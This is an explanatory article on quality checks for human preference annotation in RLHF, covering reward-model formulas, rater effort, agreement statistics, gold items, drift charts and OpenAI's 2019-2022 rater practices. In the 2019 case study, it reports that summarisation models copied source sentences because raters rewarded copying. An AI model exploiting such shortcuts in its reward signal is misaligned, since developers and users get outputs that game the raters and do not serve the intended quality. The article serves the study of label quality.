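# Quality assurance pipelines for human preference annotation

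## What can go wrong with a preference label, and where do the checks sit?

Human preference annotation is the paid work of reading two or more responses from a language model and marking the best one. Developers use these judgements to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters, or annotators, work for data vendors or through crowdwork sites. They get tired, skim, misunderstand the instructions, and have tastes of their own. A quality assurance pipeline is the series of checks that a vendor or developer runs on the raters and their labels before anyone trains a model on the labels.

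Most of this happens out of public view. In his regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many newer teams avoid the expense by using judgements from AI models instead. Outsiders do not know how the leading developers combine human and AI judgements.

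### One pair, from prompt to reward model

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, includes a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response lists factors to weigh in 356 words. The other says, in effect, that it depends on the person, and takes 53 words. The prompt and its two responses become a preference pair once a rater marks one response as better. Four raters judged each pair in MultiPref, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair as an example of disagreement among them.

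In commercial work, both responses usually come from a recent version of the model the developer is training. Models write differently, as Lambert explains, so comparisons of text from a very different model are less useful. The rater reads both responses and picks a point on a scale, which may have five steps with a tie in the middle, or eight steps with no tie. Developers then commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction, so each record contains a prompt, two responses, and one bit showing which response the rater preferred.

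Thousands of such rows go into a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, a score, for any prompt and response. Its link to the raters' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses, then

P(first response preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1.4 gives about 0.8, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, so a label that contradicts a wide gap incurs a large penalty, which pulls the two scores together. The developer then trains the language model towards responses that score well, or has it write several responses and keeps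 the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the same formula to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each choice. A rater comparing two answers about necklaces, or two pages of code, has far more to read and can make more kinds of mistakes.

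### Four causes of an unexpected label

Suppose most careful readers of the necklace pair would choose the short answer, but one rater marks the long one. The row of data doesn't record why.

A preference label can be wrong because the rater was careless. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a rater who gave 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another to a response that repeated the prompt word for word. They interpret the 47 as a sign that the rater had not looked properly, which is hard to dispute.

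A label may also be wrong because the rater lacked the competence to judge. One prompt in HelpSteer2, another public dataset, asks for a way to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One response suggests the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes and does not find generators. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics can read that response carefully and still be misled by its confident tone.

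A misread instruction is harder to spot, because the rater may be both careful and capable. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", a word that appears in many rating guidelines. One rater takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may apply that reading faithfully to every pair, and so pass any consistency test while judging a different quality from the one the developer meant. The remedy is better instructions, since replacing the rater will do little if the next one reads the word the same way.

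These three causes produce label noise, meaning labels that differ from what the rater would have chosen with care and competence, including a grasp of the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of why raters disagree, separates random variation from systematic variation. Collecting more labels per pair will dilute careless slips, which are often random, but will only reinforce a systematic error such as a misreading shared by half the workforce.

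The remaining cause is an honest difference of preference, as when some people want the six factors and others want one sentence. Zhang and colleagues looked for such differences in the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divergent when raters picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by apparent cause, allowing several causes per pair. Differences in response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Prompts open to more than one reading played a part in about a fifth of each sample. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed and others forgiven, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively.

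They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and that standard practice is wrong to treat it as noise. The figures support much of this, though perhaps not all. Their scheme has no category for a rater who did not read the responses, so a careless label on a pair that differs in length could easily be classed as "verbosity". The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes.

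*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people's preferences really differ. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries using everyday chatbot prompts and found wide differences within every country. However, they chose responses that leaned towards different values, so the survey doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary pairs of responses.

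There is no agreement on where to draw the line between error and taste. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a narrow view of taste. In the legitimate disagreement that its method models, raters agree on which of the two responses is better and differ only over how good or bad each one is. The necklace split would not qualify. Some labels also have no preference behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who rated the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Neither "taste" nor "mistake" seems to describe this well, though "mistake" fits slightly better.

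### Why there is usually no answer key

If a worker labels a photograph of a dog "cat", a supervisor who knows the correct label can count such errors and calculate an error rate. Much of the older practice of checking annotators relies on having correct labels. Lambert shows how preferences differ by comparing two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. The question has a right answer, but the choice between the poems depends on the reader. Even where facts are at stake, the preferred response need not be correct, since both may be wrong and one less so.

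The useful quantity is the preference probability p, the share of careful raters who would prefer the first response of a pair. An unexpected label is evidence against the rater when p is near 0 or 1, but not when the pair is ambiguous and p is near one half. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated p across four public datasets in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Most pairs were ambiguous in three of the datasets and clear in the fourth, Skywork. Some of the estimates came from trained preference models instead of a crowd of raters, so the exact distributions deserve some caution.

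Careful raters often disagree even on a fairly clear pair. If p is 0.8 and four of them each pick a side independently, all four agree only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴). A supervisor who investigated every dissenter would therefore often be investigating conscientious raters.

### A model of effort

Liu and colleagues put carelessness and honest difference into one small model. A rater judges a share η of items with care (the effort rate) and flips a coin on the rest. On the careful items the rater picks the first response with probability p, and on the others with probability one half. Together:

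P(rater marks the first response) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

When p = 0.8, a rater with η = 1 marks the first response 80% of the time. With η = 0.8, the sum is 0.64 + 0.10, or 74%. With η = 0.5, it is 0.40 + 0.25, or 65%. The table also includes a pair on which all careful raters agree and one on which they split evenly.

| Effort rate η | p = 1 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
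| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Low effort multiplies the probability's distance from one half by η, so at half effort a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.65. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this reduces the score gap from about 1.39 to 0.62. A reward model fitted to the half-effort labels would therefore learn a preference in the right direction but less than half as strong.

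The columns also show the central difficulty. Fully careful raters with p = 0.65 and half-careless raters with p = 0.8 produce the same distribution of votes, so nobody can tell the two groups apart from the tally on that pair. On an evenly split pair, the effort rate doesn't affect the votes at all, so even a day of such items wouldn't reveal who had been reading. A check therefore needs information beyond the ordinary votes, such as a pair whose answer is already known or a repeat judgment by the same rater.

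In 2017, before the idea of a coin-flipping rater was used in monitoring, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which is η = 0.9 in this notation. They did so because people keep making some mistakes however obvious the choice becomes, whereas in the plain Bradley-Terry formula the error rate approaches zero as the gap between the options widens. They used one value for all raters, while Liu and colleagues want to estimate η for each rater.

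The model makes some doubtful simplifications. It gives a rater the same η on every item, regardless of how long the responses are or how far into a shift the rater is. It also leaves out incompetence and misreading. A rater who saves effort by always marking the longer response will look perfectly consistent, because those choices aren't random.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative model in which low effort multiplies the score gap by a number below one. The two models differ on easy pairs. If 99% of careful raters agree on a pair, a rater at half effort gets it right about 75% of the time under the coin-flip model and about 91% under the alternative. If real raters slacken in the second way, easy test items will make them look more careful than they are.

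### The pipeline in order

Liu and colleagues explain that developers cannot judge individual raters by the final model's performance, because they pool labels from many people, often add AI-generated data, and see the results late and across dozens of measures. No one can trace a weak score back to one rater. The checks therefore come earlier, between the rater's screen and the training set. *Users as Annotators* (2025) divides them into estimation, which measures how reliable the labels are, and improvement, which retrains people or filters out bad data.

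Before the main work starts, the buyer and the vendor agree on written instructions, and a careful team tests them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, ran three pilots with five raters each and simplified its instructions during the process. In a calibration session, raters judge the same items and compare their reasons so that they interpret "helpful" in roughly the same way. Raters' standards drift over time, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends repeated calibration tasks and periodic audits.

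During the work, the vendor hides gold items (pairs with a known answer) in the rater's queue and counts how many the rater gets wrong. Some vendors add attention checks, which tell the rater explicitly or almost explicitly which answer to give. Hidden duplicates show the rater the same pair twice, and the rater's self-consistency is the share of these pairs that get the same answer both times.

After labeling, an expert judges a sample of the labels again in a spot audit. Larger operations also have reviewer tiers, in which senior raters approve, correct or reject the work of the level below. If the labels on a pair still conflict, adjudication produces a single final label by majority vote, an extra rater's judgment or a senior person's ruling. The vendor then compiles an agreement report showing how often raters gave the same answer to the same pair, usually corrected for chance. Raters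 who do badly on these measures are given less weight or removed, and sometimes their past labels are deleted too. *PrivacyAlign*, for example, deleted every annotation by the people it removed.

Lambert describes a typical contract as delivering data in six weekly batches, with the first weeks used for further calibration. He expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

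## What does agreement between raters measure?

Careless work lowers agreement between raters, but so do difficult pairs and some ways of counting matches. People still commonly treat agreement as a measure of data quality, and it is cheap to measure because it requires no answer key.

### Counting matches and subtracting chance

Percent agreement is the number of pairs on which two raters gave the same answer, divided by the number of pairs they both judged. Two raters who match on 400 pairs out of 500 have an agreement of 80%. However, two people flipping coins would match on about 250 of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

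κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual mix of answers but chose without looking at the pairs. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters agree on 80% of pairs and each picks the first response half the time. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Now suppose they still agree on 80% of pairs, but each picks the first response 80% of the time. Pₑ rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. The imbalance was more extreme in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for coordination between people and AI systems, where 98.1% of the raters' verdicts fell into one category. Chance alone would then produce about 96% agreement, so two raters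 could agree on 96% of items and have a kappa of about zero.

Kilem Gwet designed the coefficient AC1 for lopsided answers, where raters choose one response much more often than the other. It has the same form as kappa but calculates Pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, differently. For two possible answers, Pₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of answers favoring the first response, averaged across raters. Lopsided answers lower this value, whereas they raise kappa's Pₑ. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that alpha accepts any number of raters, graded scales and missing labels. It therefore suits preference annotation, where each rater usually sees only some of the pairs.

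| Measure | Main use | 80% agreement, answers equally common | 80% agreement, one answer given 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A plain count, and control charts | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters who judged the same pairs | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Many raters, with gaps in the data | about 0.60 | about 0.38 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Very lopsided answers | 0.60 | 0.71 |

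When raters mark how much better one response is than the other, their answers are often one step apart. Weighted kappa gives them partial credit, with a penalty proportional to the distance between their answers or to its square. This makes sense for a developer who trains on the strength of preferences, but less for one who keeps only the direction. On an eight-step scale with no tie, raters who choose steps 4 and 5 disagree about which response is better, while raters who choose steps 5 and 8 agree. Squared weights penalise the second pair nine times as heavily as the first, although their difference doesn't matter to the second developer.

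### The ceiling on careful raters

If a share p of careful raters prefers the first response, two of them both choose it with probability p², and both choose the other with probability (1 − p)². The probability that they agree is therefore

p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.8, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. A vendor whose pairs all have p = 0.8 cannot expect independent raters to agree more often than that, however good they are. The kappa column below assumes that the two answers are equally common.

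| p | Expected agreement between careful raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

A real dataset contains a mixture of pairs, and its ceiling on agreement is the average of the ceilings for those pairs. If a careful rater has a 0.95 probability of choosing the more popular response in half the pairs and a 0.6 probability in the other half, two such raters will agree on about 71% of the pairs.

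Effort can be added to the same calculation. Liu and colleagues derive the agreement between a rater with effort rate η and an expert who is always careful. If both people may slacken, with effort rates η₁ and η₂, the result becomes

agreement = ½ + 2η₁η₂(p − ½)²

When both answers are equally common, kappa is then η₁η₂(2p − 1)², so it depends only on the product of rater quality and pair clarity. A kappa of 0.36 could come from two fully careful raters on pairs with p = 0.8, or from two raters who each guess on 40% of items, on pairs where every careful person agrees. The raters match 68% of the time in both cases, so the agreement rate can't distinguish these cases any better than a tally of votes can.

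Raters' agreement can also exceed the ceiling, which should worry a supervisor because the formula assumes that raters choose independently. If they all pick the longer response, they will agree perfectly regardless of which response careful readers would prefer. More generally, James points out that agreement shows consistency but doesn't establish that raters are judging the intended quality.

### Order, ties and the choice of comparison

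Kappa depends on which response in each pair counts as "first", even though that choice is arbitrary. Suppose a developer always shows a new model's response on the left and an old model's on the right, and 80% of careful raters would prefer the new one on every pair. Two careful raters would agree on 68% of pairs. Since each chooses the left side 80% of the time, chance agreement is also 68%, and kappa is zero. If the developer shuffles the order, raters choose each side half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.36, even though the raters' judgements haven't changed. When the order is random, kappa equals 2Pₒ − 1, so it adds no information to the percentage agreement.

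Shuffling also exposes raters who favour one side of the screen, provided the software shuffles separately for each rater. Two raters who always click on the left agree on every pair if they see the same order, but with separate orders they agree on only about half, the same as if they chose at random.

The way ties are counted makes a large difference to raw agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 raters from a graduate course judge 720 pairs of responses, with two raters on each pair and "no preference" as an option. The two raters gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. Under a looser rule that treats a tie as compatible with either choice, agreement rose to 81%, but this rule also makes chance matches more likely. Overall, 43% of answers favoured one response, 37% the other, and 20% neither. Random answers in those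 proportions would match 36% of the time under the strict rule and 68% under the loose one. Correcting for chance removes most of the difference, giving agreement of about 0.36 under the strict rule and 0.40 under the loose one.

Merging neighbouring grades also raises percentage agreement. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), agreement among six reviewers rose from 69.3% to 75.6% when near matches on the scale counted as matches.

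Agreement also depends on whom a rater is compared with. On a pair with p = 0.8, a careful rater matches another careful rater 68% of the time, but matches the majority of a large panel 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed with one another 56% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive, while a language model agreed with their majority vote 72% of the time. Some of that gap arises because a majority vote varies less than one person's judgment. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), on emotional support from chatbots, warns against treating such a gap as proof that the model outperforms the people.

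Combining raters makes the data more reliable than any one of them. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, twice repeated an experiment in which people score the similarity of 353 pairs of words. The reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. A formula from 1910, due to Spearman and Brown, predicts the gain. If R is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has reliability

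kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Averaging five raters' scores would raise R from 0.36 for a single rater to about 0.74. The formula applies to averages of graded ratings, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes. A developer who buys one label per pair gets no benefit from averaging, so the single-rater figure applies.

### Why 0.6 is not a standard for preferences

In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch published a scale on which a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". They offered no evidence for these boundaries, but journals and project managers adopted 0.6 as a pass mark, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable.

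The pass mark makes little sense for preference data. Even fully careful raters reach a kappa of 0.6 only if about 89% of careful people would choose the same response on each pair, and 0.8 requires about 95%. Liu and colleagues found many ambiguous pairs in public datasets, so good raters will often fail on ordinary data. But two raters who each guess on a fifth of the items would pass on a set of obvious pairs, with a kappa of 0.64.

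*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) explains the mismatch. The scale dates from a time when two graduate students would typically label a balanced collection of texts under detailed guidelines. Crowdsourced raters have more varied backgrounds and training, and the questions they answer are often subjective. The paper puts the typical reliability of user preference evaluations at 0.3 to 0.5, and of judgements about toxic comments at 0.2 to 0.4.

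A team can still set a target, but it has to find out first what careful people achieve on the same pairs.

### A second group as the yardstick

Wong and colleagues propose replication, in which a second group of raters labels the same items. They tested it on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For "contemplation", agreement among raters was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. The videos, platform and instructions were the same, so the difference came from the raters.

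High agreement within each of two groups doesn't mean the groups agree with each other. When rating "contentment", raters in Mexico City had a kappa of 0.45 among themselves, and raters in Kuala Lumpur had 0.64. Pairing each rater in one city with raters in the other gave a cross-kappa of −0.03, which is about the level expected by chance. A vendor who recruits from one place could therefore report high agreement on judgments that people elsewhere don't share.

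Low agreement within each group also drags down the agreement between them. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(κ₁ × κ₂)

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the internal kappas of the two groups. On "awe", the Mexico City and Budapest groups each had an internal kappa of only 0.12, and their cross-kappa was 0.08. The normalised value was 0.69, so raters in the two cities saw the faces in fairly similar ways, though both groups found the question hard to answer.

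For a preference project, Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters relabel a random sample of the crowd's items, with at least two trusted labels on each. Suppose the trusted group has a kappa of 0.36, the crowd has 0.23, and the cross-kappa is 0.29. The normalised value is then about 1, so the two groups lean the same way on the same pairs. Under the effort model, if the trusted raters are fully careful, the crowd's effort rate is √(0.23/0.36), or about 0.8. The normalised value doesn't show this difference in effort, because carelessness cancels out of it. The estimate assumes that the crowd's tastes are no more varied than the trusted group's, and Wong and colleagues list rater diversity among the innocent reasons for a lower crowd kappa.

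### How the task changes the figure

Developers often prefer comparisons to individual scores because they expect people to compare more reliably. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having the same people compare responses and, on a separate occasion, score each one from 1 to 5. Agreement on the winner was about the same under both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.38 for winners derived from the scores and 0.40 for direct comparisons.

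However, only about a quarter of the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed in one format also drew strong disagreement in the other. The researchers conclude that ambiguity depends more on the question raters are asked than on the pair. This may be too strong a conclusion, because with two raters per pair, strong disagreement is partly chance, and some of the disputed pairs would have been different even if everyone had repeated the same task. Still, the raters' own scores and comparisons favoured the same answer only 60% of the time, which suggests that the two formats elicit somewhat different judgements.

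Agreement between the same raters can vary with the question they are asked. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional intelligence in language models, the same three raters agreed 74.6% of the time on a binary question and 57.6% of the time on which response they preferred. One pair had a kappa of 0.38 on the binary question but −0.02 on preferences, so a supervisor who saw only the preference result might have dismissed both raters.

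### Tracking agreement from week to week

The agreement rate depends strongly on the pairs and the questions, so a team needs to break it down by rater, difficulty band, task type and week. A rater's agreement rate is the share of their judgments that match other raters' judgments on the same pairs. Without the breakdown by task type, a rater who receives mostly poetry will look worse than one who receives mostly arithmetic.

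Nobody knows p for a new pair, so the bands are approximate. One method sorts pairs by other people's votes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) takes texts with three human labels, calls a text clear if two of the people agree, and tests a language model against the third. Across 13 models, agreement with that third person averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on the rest. A team checking a rater this way must leave that rater's vote out of the sorting, or the rater's own mistakes will push pairs into the hard band. Sorting by two votes is also imprecise, since two careful people will agree on half of all evenly split pairs. Another method uses the score gap from an existing preference model, but the bands will reflect that model's biases.

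Weekly figures move by chance, and a control chart helps to separate this from drift. The p chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots a proportion over time around a central line. NCSS's *P Charts* describes setting that line from an initial series of samples. By the default rule in *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, the limits lie three standard errors to either side:

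limits = P̄ ± 3√(P̄(1 − P̄)/n)

P̄ is the baseline agreement and n is the number of double-labelled pairs that week. With a baseline of 68% and 200 pairs, the limits are about 58% and 78%. If every rater's effort fell from 1 to 0.8, expected agreement would drop to 61.5%, and the week's observed agreement would usually stay within those limits. With 1,000 pairs, the limits tighten to about 64% and 72%, and the same drop in effort would usually push agreement below the lower limit.

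A single rater who slackens among careful colleagues is harder to detect. At p = 0.8, a drop in their effort from 1 to 0.8 lowers their agreement from 68% to 64.4%, and a drop that size reaches the lower limit only after about 1,500 shared pairs. On clear pairs with p = 0.95, the same change lowers agreement from 90.5% to 82.4%, and about 120 pairs are enough, which is the best practical reason for difficulty bands.

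Charting agreement separately for each rater, band and task type increases the number of false alarms, because every extra chart can produce one. Fifty raters, four bands and three task types make 600 charts. Limits at three standard errors would produce one or two false alarms a week, whereas limits at two would produce about 27. Even a real fall in agreement may not mean that the raters have become less careful. As the model in training improves, its two responses may become closer in quality, which makes agreement fall.

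*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of drift. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for unclear cases. They were not annotating preferences, but the working pattern was similar. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The cumulative kappa was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale, so anyone who read only that figure would have missed the decline. The largest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between two consecutive batches of 500 tweets and was far too large to attribute to chance.

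The students worked faster as the project went on, but speed had no clear link with agreement. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers took as a sign that they were labeling without paying attention. A preference team can similarly check how many times in a row each rater chooses the same side of the screen. If the order of the responses is shuffled, careful choices produce runs averaging about two, so much longer runs suggest a habit. This check won't catch raters who choose at random, because their runs also average about two.

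The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last label on a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels spanned more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the growing gaps to coursework deadlines. But long gaps were concentrated in the later batches, so fatigue could explain part of the drop in agreement. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking, which could explain their nearly perfect agreement. The labelling software hid their answers from one another but could not have stopped them from talking.

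## What controls have developers reported using?

A few developers have described how they checked their raters and how often those raters agreed. The most detailed accounts came from OpenAI and Anthropic between 2019 and 2022. Their raters judged summaries, story continuations and chatbot answers from models far weaker than today's, so the figures are dated. But these accounts already include most of the controls in the pipeline described earlier, as well as some of the problems.

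### Gold items in a hurry, 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters read four candidate texts and picked the best. The researchers hired them through Scale AI, a data vendor, and gave them written instructions and about 100 worked examples.

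Scale ran the quality control. It taught the task to a few trusted raters and had them label a large number of items. Items on which several of them agreed became gold items, which Scale mixed into the freelancers' queues. It kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, changed the share of gold items accordingly, and removed those who did badly. Five different raters also answered each query in a 5% subset, which let the researchers measure agreement.

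The labels were still disappointing. Two of the researchers later labelled a sample of 100 queries that five raters had already answered. On Reddit summaries, the two researchers chose the same text 61% of the time, pairs of raters did so 46% of the time, and a researcher and a rater did so 38% of the time. On cheerful story continuations, the figures were 62%, 38% and 44%, in the same order. Random guessing would give 25%.

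The raters of summaries may have agreed with one another (46%) more than with the people who wrote their instructions (38%). The gap could be chance, since the second figure has a margin of five points either way. It could also come from a shortcut the raters shared, and the trained models' behavior suggests that there was one. After training on 60,000 labels, the models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons.

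Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying, because the check is quick and copied sentences are usually accurate. They also point out that the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but never mentioned copying. A rater who rewarded copied sentences could have been following the instructions. Gold items offer little protection against this error, because the trusted raters who supplied the answers had read the same instructions.

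The pace of the work made quality problems worse, because the researchers collected labels while the model was training and retrained the reward model 19 times. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. The team often noticed a fall in quality only after a training run had finished. The gold items also became easier to recognise, because they contained text from the original model while the ordinary items came from a model whose style was changing every day.

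An earlier version of the project asked for scores from 1 to 10, which made rating quality even harder to control. If many scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a rater could get past the filter with a simple strategy. Raters also adjusted their standards as the model changed.

These checks took a good deal of labour that was not used to train the reward model. Scale discarded the work of raters it removed, and nobody trained on the answers to the quality control questions. Ziegler and colleagues say that in a short project, this extra work can easily take more labour than the labels actually used. A vendor can spread the extra work over several projects by keeping good raters on.

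### Closer contact, 2020

A year later, several of the same researchers returned to Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) and changed how they collected labels. They sent out comparisons in large batches and trained the model between batches, which gave them time to check the raters' work. They also worked directly with the raters.

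The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few people to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

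In each comparison, the rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the Reddit post. This exposed ambiguities that raters would otherwise have missed, because a summary can look clear to someone who already knows the story and still confuse a new reader. The rater then read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confidence in one to confidence in the other.

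Most comparisons each went to only one rater, but 10–20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used these shared comparisons to measure agreement and to show raters where they had differed from other raters. They occasionally labelled comparisons themselves, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, and discussed disagreements on video calls. They dismissed the weakest raters and kept good ones for the whole project.

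They also checked for drift by including in most batches some comparisons between a human-written summary and one from the same early model. If raters began to favour the human-written summaries more or less often, their standards were probably changing. Unlike weekly agreement, this check did not depend on how hard the latest pairs were. The rate at which raters favoured the human-written summaries stayed roughly constant.

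On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard errors were two and four points respectively, so the difference could easily be chance. The summaries in this set all came from one model, which the team chose because researchers had labelled the most pairs from it. For the full training data, the team estimated that raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the strongest raters on the easiest.

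Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons on which the rater or researcher was indifferent. As with ties in the previous section, this can raise the agreement rate even if the raters' judgments stay the same.

Two raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. On the pairs where the team could test this, taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually bought one label per pair so that the same money would cover more pairs.

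OpenAI reused these methods when it trained models to summarise whole books. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a process in which a second rater commented in detail on the first rater's work and the first could reply.

### Did better supervision produce the better summaries?

The two projects' agreement figures cannot be compared directly, because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two. After a simple correction for chance, agreement between raters and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from about 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 on the subset that Stiennon and colleagues tested in 2020. Agreement among the researchers themselves was nearly unchanged, at 0.48 and 0.46. The later rule on indifference probably inflates the 2020 figures, and choosing among four texts is a different task from choosing between two. Even so,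 the raters seem to have come much closer to the researchers' standard.

The models also improved. People preferred summaries from the larger 2020 model to the human-written ones, and this model did not win simply by copying. The improvement may not be due to the raters, although *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, repeats the view that low-quality feedback caused the copying in 2019.

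However, much else was different. The 2019 model had 774 million parameters, and the largest 2020 summariser had 6.7 billion. Stiennon and colleagues changed the training algorithm and used only posts whose human-written summaries fell within a narrow range of lengths. They also stopped training on news articles, where copying the opening sentences produces a summary that is hard to beat.

The models' starting point had also changed, and this may matter most. In 2019, the main models began reinforcement learning without first being trained on human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues also tried a version that was trained on them first, using the same vendor and instructions, and whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts fell from 71% to 6%. Stiennon and colleagues trained all their models on human-written summaries before reinforcement learning, so most of the copying might have disappeared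 even if nobody had spoken to the raters.

The raters' choices are better evidence that supervision had an effect. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, summaries that simply copied text from Reddit posts did poorly with raters. The shorter length limit may explain some of this reversal, but probably not all of it.

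In 2020, closely supervised raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary. The researchers checked these judgements by hand and generally agreed with them. Some of the preference for copied text that looked like poor work in 2019 may therefore have been a reasonable judgement that the reference summaries were weak.

Neither project isolated the effect of close supervision, which would require training the same model on the same pairs with labels from closely supervised raters and, separately, from loosely supervised ones. Stiennon and colleagues did try leaving out labels from raters who agreed less often with others, but the reward model did not improve.

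### Chatbot answers, 2022

Annotators can check a summary against its source text, but OpenAI's next project, InstructGPT, also covered requests such as brainstorming, which often have no source text. Some requests were on sensitive subjects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from Scale and Upwork, a freelancing site. OpenAI kept the team small so that its researchers could communicate closely with contractors who worked full-time on the task.

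Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several responses to the same prompt by quality. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Successful candidates received training, detailed instructions for each task, and access to a chat room where researchers settled awkward cases. The researchers told annotators to skip prompts that were very unclear and generally to skip subjects they lacked the expertise to judge.

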